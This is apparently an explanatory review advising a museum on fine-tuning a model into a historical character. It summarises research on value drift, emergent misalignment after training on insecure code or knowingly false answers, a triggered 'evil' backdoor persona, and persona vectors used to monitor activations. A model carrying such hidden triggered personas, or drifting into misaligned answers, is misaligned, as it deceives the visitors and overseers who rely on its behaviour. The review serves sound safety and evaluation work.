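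The fine-tune with tags is the closest to what the museum wants. With the tags in the prompt, the model said it was Voldemort, and without them it was an AI again. (The write-up gives the depth without tags as near zero but also puts the difference at only about 0.40, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.)

The wording of the system prompt changed how much the model adopted the character's values. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone gave a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. Four longer prompts that also told the model to stay in character gave a drift between 0.56 and 0.66. If the museum wants the keeper's voice more than his opinions, it could test its opening lines with and without an instruction to stay in character.

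Leading questions exaggerated several results. The tag-trained model gave the expected answer 80% of the time when a leading request asked it to step out of character and describe itself, but never when the request was open. Berczi and colleagues now use the open wordings. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same depth scores and ranked the four methods in the same order. But most other combinations of model and character had only eight samples per question, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

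The museum would have to adapt both scores. If a visitor asks the model to step out of character and it insists that it is the keeper, *Personascope* counts this as depth, but the museum's grid counts it as a failure. The value drift score would miss most of what could go wrong with a harmless character, because five of its six measures test for harm. For this reason, Marie Curie, the study's benign persona, showed almost no drift despite deep adoption, and a keeper who disapproves of bicycles would score zero.

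### Side effects of the training procedure

Some changes after a persona fine-tune are unrelated to the persona. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), researchers trained LoRAs to raise or lower five personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used a modified form of Maiya and colleagues' method and a judge calibrated against a human-validated panel. Each LoRA changed its target trait most but also affected others.

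They also trained a control LoRA with a constitution instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits, but it still changed the model. When users wrongly objected to a correct answer, the control changed how often the model apologised by almost as much as the LoRA for greater agreeableness did. Without the control, the whole effect would have seemed to come from agreeableness.

The museum can make a similar control by training a second model on the same 500 questions, with the same lines and settings but with the original assistant's answers. Changes that appear only in the keeper's model come from the keeper's answers, while changes that appear in both models probably come from the training procedure.

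*Persona Cartography* also reports results from 15-turn conversations, in which a system prompt that lowered openness gradually lost its effect while a LoRA kept openness low throughout. This is some evidence for training over prompting in long conversations, but there were only 20 conversations per method, and the researchers had not matched the methods in strength.

A fine-tune can also damage the model's ability to play *other* characters, which is why the grid includes the captain. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that training on harmful data blurs the internal distinctions between personas. They had models play 100 personas and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. If μ is a persona's average rating of a statement and σ is the standard deviation of its ten ratings, their two measures are

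$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{q}\Big[\operatorname*{SD}_{p}(\mu_{pq})\Big], \qquad R = \frac{1}{\operatorname*{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

where *p* is a persona and *q* is a statement. *Moral susceptibility*, *S*, is high when different personas give different answers. *Moral robustness*, *R*, is high when one persona keeps giving the same answer. Suppose an admiral gives "respect for authority" an average of 4 and an anarchist gives it 2. The standard deviation between them is 1, so *S* is 1. If each one's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, *R* is 4.

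Four large models, including GPT-4o, changed in the same way after fine-tuning on insecure code. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. The higher susceptibility came with cruder characters, as GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before training and 73% afterwards. None of the models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the damage.

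The secure-code control is more relevant to the museum, whose data are also harmless. Fine-tuning on *secure* code still reduced robustness by 60% on average, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. In two Qwen models, training on good medical advice with a much lower learning rate and larger batches reduced robustness by only 26%. The data differed too, so the gentler settings may not explain the whole difference, but they are easy to try. Most of the unstable ratings after training on secure code varied by a single point, so the captain would probably vary a little between visits but remain the same character.

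The evidence that the personas themselves collapse inside the model is weaker. After Qwen3-235B was trained on insecure code, its activations for 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer directions, and the measure of this variation was 10.5% lower at the last layer. Averaged over all layers, however, the difference from the control trained on secure code was only half a percentage point, and Costa and Vicente analysed one training run of each kind.

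### Watching the activations

All the tests so far depend on what the model writes. In July 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* that developers could also check the training data beforehand and watch the model's activations as it changes. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compute a persona vector at layer ℓ as the difference between two averages:

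$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

*D*⁺ contains answers the model wrote when told to show the trait, *D*⁻ contains answers it wrote when given the opposite instruction, and *h* is the average activation over an answer. A new answer's position along *v* indicates how much of the trait it contains. The museum could compute a keeper vector from the original model and measure where donor letters fall along it at every saved version of the fine-tune. This requires access to the model's activations, which commercial fine-tuning services usually don't provide.

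The readings follow behaviour in at least some cases. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with an evil persona that appears only with a trigger. The model's position along the "evil" vector stayed near its normal level without the trigger but rose sharply, along with the evil behaviour, when the trigger was present. A vector taken before the fine-tune may also remain usable afterwards, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that vectors from base checkpoints still steered the finished model.

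Persona vectors are less reliable for screening training data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers with no harmful content. After training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned responses to 4% of unrelated questions, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. A shift along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism was detectable after training, and it grew with how wrong the training answers were.

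Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same false facts. One dataset used answers from a model told to assert the fact and never admit it was false, and the other used answers from a model told to describe a world where the fact was true. Training on the first caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, yet a persona-vector screen gave similar readings for both datasets. The screen detected the falsehood but not how much misalignment it would cause. They also point out that the screen covers only traits that someone thought of in advance.

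This matters for the keeper, who says it is 1894 even though the model was trained on later text. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so nothing in the data explained why the answers were false. The museum keeps its opening lines, which explain the date and may make the problem milder. Nobody has tested this with a historical character.

For some traits, the usual method gives no vector. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits in two models, and one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples, so *D*⁺ was empty. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of that model did work. The museum might run into the same refusal with the diarists' prejudices, the traits it would most like to monitor.

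Using the vectors during training also has side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination while adding the hallucination vector to their activations. At the strongest setting, all three still hallucinated in at least 70% of answers. But the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench set fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while MMLU scores and coherence barely changed.

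That change happened to be an improvement. With a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the score on one safety benchmark improved from 67% to 61% (lower is better), but on another the model complied with 59% of unsafe prompts, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the museum's check of general ability should measure refusals on more than one benchmark, whether or not the museum uses steering.

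The keeper vector may be most useful for deciding which letters to read. From 3,000 test letters, the staff could read the hundred that score highest on the vector, where leaks should be most common if it works. They should also read a hundred others at random, because the vector could miss a letter that expresses the keeper's opinions without using his vocabulary.
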